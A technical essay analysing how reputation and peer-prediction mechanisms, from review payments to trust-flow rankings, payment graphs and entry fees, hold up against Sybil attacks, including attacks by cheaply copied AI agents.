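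The payments that Jurca and Faltings print for this case go up to $5,569, but most of the entries seem to be missing a decimal point. They don't work as printed, because an attacker with one good experience among its five accounts would earn almost five times as much by claiming two. If we divide every entry except 1,530 and 1,125 by ten, telling the truth pays best in all six cases, by roughly the required margin of $1. The largest payment is then $1,530, and an honest report about a plumber costs about $245 on average, over two hundred times the price without an attacker.

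To see whether the plumber example was typical, Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random problems, with between 2 and 20 possible levels of quality and up to 25 reports. In the 2007 version of the work, they found that the payments could usually deter an attacker who held all but one of the reports. However, the cost grew roughly linearly until the attacker held half of the reports and exponentially after that, so half is a sensible practical limit.

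### Why a majority can be tolerated at all

Jurca and Faltings also studied colluders who can't share their earnings. They looked for payments that would make truth-telling a dominant strategy for these colluders, meaning that each one does best by telling the truth whatever the other colluders report. No such payments exist once colluders make up more than half of the reporters.

An example with three reports shows why. Alice and Ben may be colluding, and the third client is honest. Alice thinks the honest client has a 39% chance of saying "good" after bad work and an 87% chance after good work. Suppose Ben says "good" with a probability of 87% after bad work and 39% after good work. In both cases, the other two reports are both "good" 34% of the time, both "bad" 8% of the time, and different 58% of the time. The site's payment to Alice depends only on her report and the number of "good"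 reports from the other two, so the same report pays her more on average in both cases, and telling the truth can't be her best choice in both.

A larger group of colluders can cancel out the honest reports in the same way whenever it outnumbers them. Payments can still work when colluders make up exactly half of the reporters. With four plumbing reports, two of them from colluders, the largest payment is only $3.58. In the simulations, this protection cost almost nothing until colluders made up a third of the reporters, after which its cost rose exponentially.

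Payments can deter a Sybil attacker who controls five reports out of six, but not separate colluders with the same share, even though the Sybil attacker can pool both information and money. This is possible because the Sybil payments guarantee less. Ben's behaviour in the example would cost a single principal money, so the designer doesn't have to guard against it. The payments also leave individual accounts free to lie. An account that got bad work can report "good" if another that got good work reports "bad", because the site only needs the total to be right. For the same share of reports, though, deterring a Sybil attacker costs more than deterring separate colluders.

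### What happens to ordinary clients

These results assume that everyone outside the attack reports honestly, whatever they are paid for it. This is a strong assumption, because the linear program for the Sybil case has no constraint requiring the payments to give an ordinary client a reason to be honest, and in the plumber example they don't give her one.

Suppose Alice has one account and the other five clients are all honest. Under the payments designed for an attacker with three accounts, she can expect:

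| Alice's experience | Expected pay for "good" | Expected pay for "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | $3.72 | $7.41 |
| Bad work | $22.22 | $8.65 |

Alice earns more by lying in both cases. After bad work, there is a 30% chance that all the others will report "bad", and she then earns $45.54 for being the only one to report "good". Trying this would reduce the payments to the attacker's other accounts, which deters the attacker, but Alice has no other accounts.

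Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that payments built for one size of attack may not formally deter a smaller one. They expected the payments to do so in practice, but those in their own example don't. A designer could add conditions for single-account clients to the linear program, though this can only raise the cost. They left to future work the realistic case of several attackers who each control several identities.

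Underestimating how many accounts the attacker has is just as dangerous. If it has four accounts instead of the assumed three, and three of them got good work, it earns $8.80 by reporting truthfully and $13.83 by claiming four good jobs. A principal that can copy an agent in seconds can read the payment table before deciding how many accounts to open.

### Accounts that observed nothing

The formula for V(r|c) also assumes that each of the attacker's identities has had a real experience. A human reviewer with three accounts probably hired the plumber only once, and an AI agent that opens accounts to collect the payments may never have hired him, so these accounts have no true total to report.

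The attacker can still work out which reports pay best. Suppose it holds three of the six accounts, the payments are the ones designed for that case, and the other three clients are honest:

| What the attacker's three accounts saw | Best-paid reports | Average income |
|---|---|---|
| Three real jobs | The truth | $14.84 |
| One real job, two accounts saw nothing | Two "good" and one "bad" after good work; one "good" and two "bad" after bad work | $14.05 |
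| Nothing | Two "good" and one "bad" | $13.85 |

Three real jobs are worth only 99 cents more to the attacker than none. A client with one real job who would earn $4.95 from an honest account can nearly triple her income by adding two empty accounts. The payments reward the attacker for adding identities, so they aren't Sybil-proof. They make honesty the best policy only when the number of identities is fixed and every identity has something to report.

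The false reports also damage the rating. After one good job, the attacker does best by inventing a complaint. If it has seen no jobs, it submits two "good" reports and one "bad" whatever the plumber is like, which greatly overrates a bad plumber who satisfies 15% of his clients.

No choice of payments in the table can fix this. Jurca and Faltings rule out negative payments because most websites can't fine their reviewers. If payments are never negative and sometimes positive, at least one way of guessing has a positive expected income, so it is always worth opening a free account just to submit guesses. The operator has to check that each report comes from a real transaction, charge for accounts, or find a way to make uninformed reporters lose money.

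### Outside gains and different beliefs

A plumber's rival has reasons to lie that the payment table doesn't include. The one-dollar margin has to outweigh everything the attacker stands to gain from a false total, across all their accounts. Payments scale with the margin, so deterring a lie worth $50 means multiplying every payment by 50. With three fakes among six reports, an honest report would then cost about $247 on average, and the largest payment would be $2,277. An agent marketplace where a good rating brings in thousands of dollars of business can't realistically pay enough to deter manipulation.

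The calculations also require the clients and the site to start from the same beliefs. Jurca and Faltings, in *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, tested how much this matters with a similar example, in which lying brings an outside benefit worth 5% of the product's price. The site estimates an 80% chance that the product is good. A difference of two percentage points is enough to make lying more profitable than telling the truth, since a client who estimates 82% and then has a bad experience expects to gain 8.7% of the price by lying and only 8.2% by being truthful.

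Payments designed to tolerate differences of up to ten points cost about ten times as much. Asking customers to state their beliefs doesn't help much either. In the same example, the customer could falsely claim to have initially thought the product had an 11% chance of being good, report a good experience, and expect 17.6% of the price instead of the 8.8% expected from being fully honest.

Jurca and Faltings argue that most clients' beliefs will stay close to the site's, because the site's published ratings summarise everyone's past experience. A Sybil attack weakens that argument, because clients who suspect that some past reports were fake will discount them by different amounts.

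### Payments for verifiers

More recent work on robust peer prediction comes mainly from blockchain research, where programs earn money for checking each other's computations. Unlike a review site, a blockchain can hold a deposit and take some of it away. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) use such deposits in *It Takes Two* to deal with reporters who report without checking.

The problem is the "verifier's dilemma". If checking works well, nobody cheats, so a verifier who expects every computation to be honest can save effort by approving everything unchecked. Once all the verifiers do this, cheating becomes profitable again. The proposed system plants, in some of the work, harmless flags that a verifier can find only by checking. It then compares the verifiers' reports with each other.

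The payments again come from a linear program, but this one allows penalties. A verifier who checks and reports honestly must earn at least δ after subtracting the cost of the computation. One who reports something else, or reports without checking, must expect to lose at least δ. The design starts with two verifiers and extends to larger groups by scoring each verifier against every other one and averaging the results.

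The averaging gives a simple bound on the damage that rogue verifiers can do to everyone else's incentives. If M is the largest reward or penalty in the table and there are n verifiers, one rogue can shift another verifier's expected pay by at most 2M/(n − 1). Honest checking therefore remains the best choice as long as the number of rogues is no more than

δ/(2M) × (n − 1).

Zhao and colleagues work through an example based on checking the training of a machine-learning model. The margin is 0.2 and the largest payment is 7.4, in units of the cost of recomputing one stage of training. Honest checking still pays if up to about 4.5% of the work is fraudulent. But the formula guarantees protection only against rogues who make up to 1.35% of the other verifiers, so a group needs 75 members before it can tolerate one. Larger payments would raise this guaranteed share a little, but no payment table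 in this example can raise it above about 2.6%. The bound covers the worst case, so the system may survive more rogues if they aren't trying to do as much damage as possible.

The main analysis leaves out Sybil attacks, on the grounds that blockchains already make voting power expensive. Its guarantee against collusion also assumes that colluders don't pool their observations, but a single principal running many accounts would. Zhao and colleagues show that when a rule averages pairwise scores and favours agreement, colluders who pool their observations and find they saw different things can always earn more by all giving the same report. In a large group, what each answer pays depends mostly on what outsiders report, so the answer that pays best for one of the attacker's accounts pays best for all of them.

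Zhao and colleagues suspect that any rule for a single task will have this problem under mild assumptions. The Jurca and Faltings payments avoid it for yes/no reports because they depend on the full count of reports rather than an average of separate comparisons. But this result assumes that observing is free. If each check costs money, a principal with several verifiers has a reason to check once and copy the answer. Zhao and colleagues consider this copying fairly harmless, since somebody has done the check. That is reasonable when the system only has to accept or reject a piece of work and one check nearly settles the matter, but not for a rating that counts each report as a separate experience.

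Fakes can also profit without checking anything. In the same example, the penalties make a lone verifier who reports fraud without looking lose 0.2 on average, but two verifiers who both report fraud earn 7.4 from being compared with each other. On a panel of 20, three fakes who always report fraud would each earn about 0.6, more than the 0.28 that an honest verifier earns for checking the work on a panel without fakes.

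Later work mostly still relies on an assumption about identities, but makes it in a different place. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking the output of language models run by strangers, draws its verifiers at random, possibly in proportion to their stake. Its proof assumes that each verifier is honest with some fixed, independent probability. If a principal can easily add dishonest verifiers to the pool, each one lowers that probability, so the protection depends on whatever limits entry to the pool.

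*Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) calls most mechanisms of this type surprisingly brittle. It also says that research on networks of privately owned physical equipment has tended to assume that the share of attackers is capped and that everyone else is unconditionally honest. Jurca and Faltings made the same assumption of honesty about the plumber's other clients.

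Song and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, study oracles, the services that supply blockchains with facts about the outside world. They point out that Zhao and colleagues don't model a source that manipulates what the verifiers see. Many honest verifiers don't help if they all examine the same doctored sample. Song and colleagues add that payment rules that compare answers across many tasks can't be used when there is only one physical site to measure. The operator of such a site must use single-task payments, which depend heavily on how many of the reporters are real.

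## Letting trust start from known parties

Another defence against Sybil attacks is to weigh support by who vouches for the supporting accounts, rather than by how many accounts there are. Before hiring a plumber, Alice might ask a friend, who might pass on a neighbour's recommendation. A thousand strangers who praise the plumber and each other wouldn't change her mind unless someone she trusts also trusted them.

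An attacker can open accounts for free and link them to each other in any pattern, but it can't create a link from Alice or her friends, because they decide whom to trust. Researchers call a link from an honest participant to one of the attacker's accounts an attack edge. If the attacker's influence depends only on its attack edges, adding fake accounts alone doesn't increase that influence, even if the fake accounts outnumber the honest participants.

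### Copying the whole network

Most public ratings treat all identities alike. Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no rating that does this can be Sybil-proof.

A trust network can be drawn as arrows that show who trusts whom and how much. A reputation function uses these arrows to give each member a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, so that two members who swap all their arrows also swap scores. PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by the links between them, is symmetric. A function's rankings are Sybil-proof if no member can use extra identities to catch up with anyone who was ahead of them.

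Suppose a network has 50 members, with Wendy rated highest and Victor near the bottom. Victor opens 50 accounts, one for each member including himself, and links them to one another in the same way as the originals. The network now has two identical halves with no links between them. A symmetric function scores members only by the pattern of links, and swapping the halves leaves that pattern unchanged, so Wendy and her copy must get the same score. Victor owns the copy, so he now has an account rated as highly as hers. The argument works for every symmetric function except one that gives all members the same score, which would be useless as a rating.

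If the site lists tied accounts in random order, Victor's account appears above Wendy's half the time. With 99 copies of the network, which take 4,950 accounts, one of his is on top 99% of the time. Software can easily copy a whole network, but Victor may not need to, since *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger theorem in which the attacker adds only one identity.

If an operator noticed the duplicate and lowered the ratings of the newer half, ratings would depend on account age as well as the pattern of trust, so the operator would no longer be treating all identities alike.

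The proof doesn't apply to scores calculated from Alice's viewpoint. Victor can copy Alice along with everyone else, but the scores start from the real Alice's trust, which can reach the copied accounts only through Victor. However, Alice and Ben can then see different scores for the same plumber, so there may no longer be a single public ranking. An operator can restore one by choosing some trusted accounts as everyone's starting point, but then everyone depends on that choice.

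### Trust as a flow

Starting from Alice isn't enough by itself to prevent Sybil attacks. One version of PageRank follows links at random and, with probability ε at each step, jumps back to a set of trusted pages. According to *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009), an attacker can still multiply a page's score by up to 1/ε, which is almost sevenfold if ε is 15%.

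Maximum flow gives a tighter limit. It treats each trust link as a pipe and scores a person by how much could flow to them from Alice. Suppose the links have these capacities:

- Alice trusts Ben 4 and Chloe 3.
- Ben trusts Dev 2 and Victor 1.
- Chloe trusts Erin 2 and Dev 1.

Dev scores 3, because 2 units can reach him through Ben and 1 through Chloe. Erin scores 2 and Victor scores 1.

Victor now creates a hundred fake identities, sets his trust in each to 1,000, and sets each one's trust in his plumbing firm to 1,000. The firm's score is still 1, because all trust flowing from Alice to the firm has to pass through the link from Ben to Victor. The firm would have scored the same if Victor had vouched for it directly, so the fakes add nothing. This follows from the max-flow min-cut theorem, under which the maximum flow from Alice to a target equals the smallest total capacity whose removal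 would cut the target off from her.

Victor can still improve his rank by lowering other participants' scores. Suppose that Farid gets 1 unit of trust through Victor and 0.5 through Chloe. His score of 1.5 puts him ahead of Victor, but if Victor withdraws his trust, Farid drops to 0.5 and falls behind him. Loiseau therefore lists maximum flow as Sybil-proof for scores but not for ranks. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, describe it as Sybil-proof for both, but they assume that participants report their past dealings honestly, so Victor couldn't hide his link to Farid.

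PathRank, another method that Loiseau covers, passes both tests. It ranks people by the length of their shortest route of trust from Alice, where stronger links count as shorter. Anyone ahead of Victor is closer to Alice than he is, so their shortest route can't run through him and he can't lengthen it. However, PathRank ignores any support that reaches someone by other routes.

### When the fakes vote

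A Sybil-proof score for each account doesn't guarantee a Sybil-proof vote. In the example, each of Victor's fakes has a score of 1, the same as Victor. If a site weights votes by these scores and adds them up, the fakes win easily:

| How the site counts | Dev and Erin | Victor and 100 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per account | 2 | 101 |
| Votes weighted by each account's own score | 5 | 101 |
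| One flow from Alice to all the voters at once | 5 | 1 |

In the last row, the voters compete for the same pipes, so Victor and all his fake identities have to share the single unit that comes through Ben.

Tran and colleagues built a voting system called SumUp on this principle. Their main difficulty was that a joint flow also restricts honest votes. If every link carries one vote, Alice can't collect more votes than she has links, and most people on the social networks they studied had only a few. SumUp therefore gives more capacity to the links near her. She hands out roughly as many tickets as there are votes to collect. Each person who receives tickets keeps one and passes the rest outwards, and a link's capacity is one plus the number of tickets passed along it. Links beyond the reach of the tickets carry one vote each, so an attacker there gets one vote per attack edge, however many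 fake identities it has.

In tests of SumUp on the YouTube and Flickr networks and a synthetic one, with 100 attack edges added, the attacker got about one vote per edge on average. SumUp still collected more than 90% of honest votes when less than 1% of honest users voted. An earlier system, SybilLimit, accepted about 30 fake identities per attack edge on the YouTube network.

The protection is much weaker if the attacker is close to Alice. In a test where one of the vote collector's four links was an attack edge, the attacker cast 800 votes and beat 400 honest users. SumUp then relied on the collector to report bad votes, and each report reduced the capacity of every link along the votes' route. One report cut the attacker's votes on the next item to 97. But Alice can report only votes she knows are false, and by then the first vote has already misled her.

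Tran and colleagues also ran SumUp on past votes from Digg, a news site that promoted popular articles to its front page, with Digg's founder as the collector. They flagged 800 articles for which SumUp could collect less than half of the votes. In a random sample of 30 of these, about half showed no obvious sign of an attack, so a low share of collected votes is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove fraud.

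All of this assumes attack edges are scarce. Tran and colleagues expected them to be, because winning someone's trust takes human effort. An AI agent can hold thousands of friendly conversations or do thousands of small favours at once, so this assumption is less safe than it was in 2009. An attacker can also buy an established account, along with the trust its owner earned.

### Giving newcomers influence slowly

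A newcomer whom nobody trusts has the same position in the network as a fake. One answer is to let newcomers earn influence by being right. The influence limiter, an algorithm from Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), does this using Alice's own later ratings as the trusted standard.

A recommender system predicts how much Alice will like each item and adjusts the prediction as ratings come in from others. When Alice rates the item herself, the system can tell whether each earlier rating moved the prediction towards her opinion or away from it, and it keeps a running total for each rater. On the next item, it limits each rater's effect so that the most damage they could do is no greater than the net good they have done so far, plus a small starting allowance of c/n. The operator sets n to the largest number of fakes it wants to withstand,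 and c to the total damage it will accept from all of them.

Suppose the operator will accept damage equal to one completely wrong prediction from an attacker with 100 accounts. Each new rater then starts with 1% of the influence needed to do that damage alone. If every useful rating doubled her influence, she would have full influence after seven useful ratings. To limit an attacker with a million accounts to the same damage, the operator would have to start each rater at a millionth of full influence, and she would need 20 useful ratings to reach it.

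During this period the system discards much of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost per honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c), so guarding against ten times as many fakes raises the limit on this loss by only a fixed amount. They also proved that any equally robust system must lose information at this rate in the worst case, because random guessers sometimes look well informed. If a million accounts guess at random on yes/no questions, about one will get the first 20 right. The system can't trust an informed rater with that record without also trusting the lucky guesser.

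A recommender could therefore withstand an unlimited number of fakes only by ignoring everyone, which would make it useless. The operator has to choose a value for n, which is hard when agents can be copied so easily.

The limit on damage also applies to the net total. An account that has helped Alice choose fifty cheap items can use the credit it earned to mislead her about one expensive item, because the algorithm counts prediction errors, not money lost. The algorithm also needs frequent feedback from her, which is feasible for an agent that makes hundreds of small purchases a day but not for someone who hires a plumber every few years.

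Simpler systems put newcomers in a lower tier. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. New agents get a fixed minimum weight, can't review or dispute other agents' work, and submit contributions to a queue with extra checks. They gain review rights once they have enough interactions and a good enough record. In simulations with 100 agents, the full set of rules accepted material with a precision of 82.6% under moderate adversity, compared with 79.1% for a simple majority vote. Under heavier stress, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%.

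Johnson leaves a full analysis of attackers to later work, and the tiers are clearly vulnerable to Sybil attacks. The influence limiter divides a fixed allowance among all the expected fakes, but a tier system lets each account qualify separately. A principal with a hundred agents can have each agent submit harmless contributions until it qualifies, then use all hundred votes together.

Some disadvantage to newcomers is hard to avoid. As Prost recounts, Friedman and Resnick showed that where people can easily replace their pseudonyms, the community has to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient. With an entry fee, newcomers pay money instead of losing influence. Friedman and Resnick's alternative is a free pseudonym that its holder can't replace, but someone would have to make sure that nobody gets two.

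### The MeritRank trilemma

In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) suggest that these compromises reflect a general limit. They conjecture that a reputation system can't be generalizable, trustless and Sybil-resistant at once. A generalizable system can assess any kind of contribution, and a trustless one doesn't rely on particular trusted parties. They use "Sybil-resistant" in the strict sense that extra identities bring no unfair gain at all.

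They support the conjecture by examining three kinds of system. A trusted service that checks identities can rate anything and keep out fake identities, but everyone has to trust it. Cryptographic proofs need no trusted party and can show that a computer has stored a file or done a calculation, but not that someone wrote a helpful review. Peer feedback covers any kind of work and needs no authority, but fake identities can supply it.

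This classification of designs is useful but isn't a proof, and the answer depends on how Sybil-resistance is defined. PathRank accepts any kind of feedback, needs no central authority and passes Cheng and Friedman's test. It fails a test based on the combined score of all the fakes, because Victor can place a hundred of them just behind himself.

MeritRank keeps peer feedback but aims for a weaker guarantee, that the fakes' combined score can't exceed a fixed multiple of what the attacker earned by honest work. One version sends random walks along the links from a trusted starting point and scores people by how often the walks reach them. At each step a walk ends with probability α, which Nasrulin and colleagues set to 0.4 in many of their tests. At most 60% of the walks that reach the attacker can then go on to a first fake, 36% to a second, and so on. These shares add up to 1.5, so however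 the attacker arranges the fakes, together they can't score more than 1.5 times what the attacker does. Ending walks this way also lowers the scores of honest people who are many steps from the starting point.

The method also penalizes accounts that nearly all the walks reach through the same intermediary, since walks would reach fakes behind a single attack edge in this way. They would also reach an honest newcomer with only one friend in the network through a single intermediary.

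Nasrulin and colleagues tested these rules on 153 weeks of forum activity at MakerDAO, an online organisation that runs a cryptocurrency lending system. The data covered 2,057 participants, and the simulated attacker started as one of the ten most reputable. Both rules limited the attacker's gain. Making old reputation fade over time made the attack more profitable, because it gave new feedback more weight and the attacker could always add new fake identities.

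### Anduin: trust from payments

Trust networks need people to declare whom they trust, but AI agents that buy services from each other rarely leave ratings. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use payments instead. They did the work at Circle, which issues the USDC stablecoin, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Most of the payments they studied were in USDC, so Circle has a commercial interest in making such payments more useful.

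The data come from x402, a system that lets software pay for a web service as part of the request. They cover 157 days, from March 23 to August 26, 2026, and include 66,073,201 payments on 16 blockchains, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent.

Suppose Alice's agent has paid a data service, and Ben's agent has paid that service and a translation service Alice hasn't tried. Anduin treats these payments as a route from Alice through the data service and Ben to the translation service. Ben is a co-user, meaning a buyer who shares at least one provider with Alice. The amounts paid set the capacity of each link.

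To promote its own translation service, an attacker can have a thousand fake buyers pay the service. This costs only transaction fees because the attacker keeps the money. But to create a route from Alice, the fake buyers must also pay the data service, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. The attacker can't fake payments from Alice, no matter how much it spends.

Ramji and colleagues compare three ratings, which differ in how they combine several co-users. Suppose that Alice has paid the data service $4, Ben has paid $8 to each of the two services, and Chloe has paid $1 to each:

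- **Maximum flow** makes Ben and Chloe share the $4 that Alice spent, so the translation service scores 4.
- **Summed flow** gives each co-user a separate copy of Alice's $4. Ben contributes 4 and Chloe contributes 1, for a score of 5.
- **Amplified flow** multiplies Alice's $4 by the number of co-users who have paid both services, and lets them share the result. Here that makes 2 × $4 = $8, and the score is 8.

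Under all three, an attacker whose fakes have spent m dollars at Alice's known providers can't give its own service a score above m, however many fakes it uses. Maximum flow also caps every score at the total that Alice has spent. The cap adds protection, but many services reach it and tie, which makes maximum flow a poor rating. For 78% of the buyers in the tests, several candidates had the same score.

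The tests used payments from the 90 days to June 21. Of 136,646 buyers in that period, only 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days, and 813 of those paid an established provider they hadn't used before. For these 813, Ramji and colleagues checked how often each rating's top-ranked provider was the one the buyer chose next. They then calculated the cheapest way for an attacker to rank its own service first, or in the top 25, for all 813 buyers. The buyers had spent $41,331 altogether.

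| Rating | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Share of buyers' spending | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% | $310 |
| Co-users' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | 0.0% | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users (collaborative filtering) | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11.3% | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10.5% | $494 |
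| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20.0% | $554 |

Collaborative filtering, the "customers who bought this also bought" method, predicts the next purchase about as well as amplified flow but is 23 times cheaper to manipulate. It counts a fake buyer who spends a cent at the data service as much as Ben. Amplified flow raises the scores of honest services, but an attacker still has to pay a dollar for each point.

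A cost of 20% is a real obstacle, but it won't stop every attack. An attacker who expected first place to earn a profit of more than a fifth of these buyers' spending would still go ahead. The 20% is also an average, and the cost varies widely between buyers. The biggest buyer spent $12,612, and the attacker could take first place on its list for $291, or 2.3%. A place in the top 25 on every buyer's list costs 1.3% of the buyers' spending. The attacker also receives whatever services its fakes pay for, and may be able to use or resell them.

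### Bought links and bad services

Anduin's guarantee assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers Alice already uses. Suppose the attacker does control one, and Alice has paid it $5. A hundred fake identities can each pay this provider $5 and then pay the attacker's new service $5, and the attacker gets all the money back. The 200 payments cost about $3.40 in fees, at the average of 1.7 cents that Ramji and colleagues use. Maximum flow limits what the new service gains through this provider to 5 points, but summed and amplified flow, the two ratings that work well as recommendations, lose their protection and give it 500.

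In a market where the median payment is one cent, it may not be hard for an attacker to become a known provider by selling a cheap service that works. The attacker could also arrange for an existing known provider to keep 10% of what the fake identities pay and secretly return the rest, which would cut the cost of the attack by 90%. The blockchain would show the payments but not necessarily the refund.

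The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has paid the service that the attacker is promoting, on the grounds that a genuine purchase reflects genuine service. But an honest buyer may pay once and get nothing useful. Her payment still creates a link, and Anduin has no way to record that she was dissatisfied. Just over half of the buyer–provider pairs in the data had only one payment, which could mean that the buyer was dissatisfied or didn't need the service again.

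The accuracy test doesn't settle this, because it measures whether a rating predicts what a buyer will pay for next, not whether the purchase turned out well. Popular services may often be good, but a bad service with effective advertising would also score well. Counting the number of different days on which a buyer paid a provider gives more weight to repeat business. This raised the share of correct first choices under amplified flow to 25.5%, the best result in the study, and it forces an attacker to wait as well as pay. Ramji and colleagues left it out of their main cost comparison because they couldn't assign a monetary cost to the waiting.

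New buyers get no ratings because they have no known providers to start from, and a new service has no rating until a co-user pays for it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that newcomers begin with a curated list, which means trusting whoever compiles it. A company that copies an agent has a similar problem. If the copy gets its own wallet, it starts with no history. If it shares the original's wallet, it can use the ratings immediately, but Anduin then treats the two agents as one buyer and combines purchases they made for unrelated tasks.

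## Charging for identities with fees and stake

Anduin makes a convincing payment history expensive. An operator can also charge for identities directly, with a fee for each new account or a stake that each account has to lock up. The operator only has to make the identities needed for an attack cost more than the attack is worth. It doesn't need to know who people are or whom they trust.

Charging for identities suits AI agents well because software can pay a fee in seconds, a newcomer can take part at once, and a thousand copies of an agent cost a thousand times as much as one. An honest client needs only one account while an attacker needs several, so a modest charge might seem enough to stop the attacker without putting off the client.

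### How high a fee can go

Suppose an attack is worth V to the attacker and needs m fakes. Each fake costs a fee of c and earns w in payments for its reports. The attacker's profit is V + mw − mc, so the fee deters the attack if

m(c − w) > V.

Honest reporters pay the same fee. If each of them earns b from reporting, they stay only if c is no higher than b. Even the highest fee they will accept can therefore deter only attacks worth less than

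m(b − w).

A fee works only if honest reporters earn more than fakes, and in the plumber example they earn only slightly more. These figures are again new calculations from the prices and probabilities that Jurca and Faltings chose. With ten honest clients and four fakes reporting "bad", each fake earns about $1.11 and a client who always tells the truth averages $1.17. If the fee is $1.17, the attacker loses less than seven cents on each fake.

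If clients believe the fee will keep attackers out, the limit is higher, because they expect to earn the usual $1.40 and will pay up to that much for an account. But if an attack gets through and the clients learn to report "bad" too, everyone earns $2.62, and any fee high enough to drive out the fakes would also drive out the clients.

| What clients expect | Client's average income | Fake's income | Largest attack a fee can deter |
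|---|---|---|---|
| Four fakes, and clients who tell the truth anyway | $1.17 | $1.11 | $0.26 |
| No attack, because the fee works | $1.40 | $1.11 | $1.18 |
| Four fakes, and clients who also report "bad" | $2.62 | $2.62 | $0 |

A larger crowd of honest clients helps deter attacks. With 1,000 of them, an attacker needs about 381 fake identities to make a satisfied client lie, and a fee of $1.40 deters attacks worth up to about $79. However, a rival also gains more from ruining a plumber who has that many clients.

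The site could instead raise its payments and its fee together. To deter a $50 attack on the plumber with ten clients, it would have to multiply both by about 42. The fee would be $59, and a matching report would pay $65 for "good" or $111 for "bad". On average, the fees would cover the payments. But two honest clients disagree about one time in five, so about one client in five would lose $59 for an honest review, and few people would take that risk to review a plumber.

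These figures assume that the attacker uses each account once. If the fake accounts also review other plumbers, each earns $2.22 over two reviews, which more than covers a one-off fee of $1.40. Using each account k times cuts the fee per attack to c/k. Honest clients can also spread the fee over several reviews, but someone who hires a plumber every few years will post far fewer than software that posts all day. Charging for every report would remove this advantage.

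A reward split equally among identities raises a similar problem. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, give an example with a pot of 10 and a cost of 0.1 per identity. If there are three other identities, a player with one identity nets 2.4 and a player with two nets 3.8. Extending their arithmetic gives a maximum net of 6.8, at 14 identities.

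A fee of 1.5 would remove any gain from a second identity, but it would also take 60% of each honest player's share of 2.5. The percentage needed rises with the number of participants, reaching 98% when there are 100.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also consider shrinking the pot as more identities join. This can make duplicates unprofitable even when creating them is free, but it also leaves much less for honest participants. If shares are equal, each additional identity has to at least halve everyone's share, so ten honest participants would split at most about 0.2 of the original 10.

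### Why newcomers pay dues

Even if an operator charges newcomers nothing, the other participants may make them bear a loss instead. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows why with a model of a large community whose members meet in random pairs. If both members cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

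When names are permanent, people can remove any net gain from cheating by cooperating with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. But a cheater who can replace their name for free can take the 2 points and come back as a newcomer, so treating newcomers well rewards cheating.

In theory, the community could deter every selfish player by threatening to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats. But a single mistake would then end all cooperation, and a malicious player could end it deliberately. Friedman and Resnick found a more robust arrangement in which established members sometimes cheat newcomers, and newcomers cooperate anyway. This treatment makes a new identity worth less than an old one with a clean record.

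Real communities do something similar. When strangers traded cards for the game *Magic* online, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope the other would send one back. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately.

The dues are wasteful because most newcomers have done nothing wrong. If a fraction α of members leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the community loses α/(2 − α) of the value of full cooperation. The loss is 5.3% if members stay for ten rounds on average and 14.3% if they stay for four. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large community where members occasionally make mistakes, if fewer than 30% leave each round. Rapid turnover is likely where principals create agents for a single short job.

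Their model covers people who abandon a bad name, but not someone who runs many names at once. Dues are a weaker defence against the latter because, on a site where participants choose whom to deal with, an attacker's new accounts could pay their dues to its old ones.

An entry fee replaces the dues with money, which needn't be wasted. Friedman and Resnick suggest dividing each round's fees among the members active in the previous round, so that someone who keeps one name gets back about what she paid. Holding many accounts at once is a problem here too, because an attacker with half of the accounts would collect half of the refunds.

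Differences in wealth make it hard to set a fee, even without refunds. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters a hundred times as much to the poor as to the rich. Cheating once gains a player 1 point. A fee that takes 1 point from a rich player takes 100 from a poor one, who can expect to earn only about 10 from taking part. A fee high enough to deter the rich therefore shuts out the poor, and an intermediate fee may shut out some of the poor without deterring the richest. This is one reason Friedman and Resnick preferred irreplaceable pseudonyms, an early form of personhood credential.

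### Splitting a stake

A system can also use stake, weighting each report in proportion to the money behind it. Ten accounts with $10 each then have no more influence than one account with $100, so an attacker needs more money to gain influence, however many identities it creates.

This neutrality depends on the weighting rule. For a stake of 100, three common choices give:

| Weight of a stake s | One account with 100 | Ten accounts with 10 each | Effect of splitting |
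|---|---|---|---|
| s (linear) | 100 | 100 | None |
| √s (concave) | 10 | 31.6 | More than triples the weight |
| s² (convex) | 10,000 | 1,000 | Cuts the weight by 90% |

When accounts are free, a concave rule reduces the influence of large holders only if they don't split their stake. *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?* (2023) proposes square-root weights to reduce this influence. Suppose one principal holds 900 and a hundred others hold 1 each. Linear weights give the large holder 90% of the vote, and square-root weights reduce this to 23%. If accounts are free, the large holder can get the 90% back by opening 900 accounts with a stake of 1 each.

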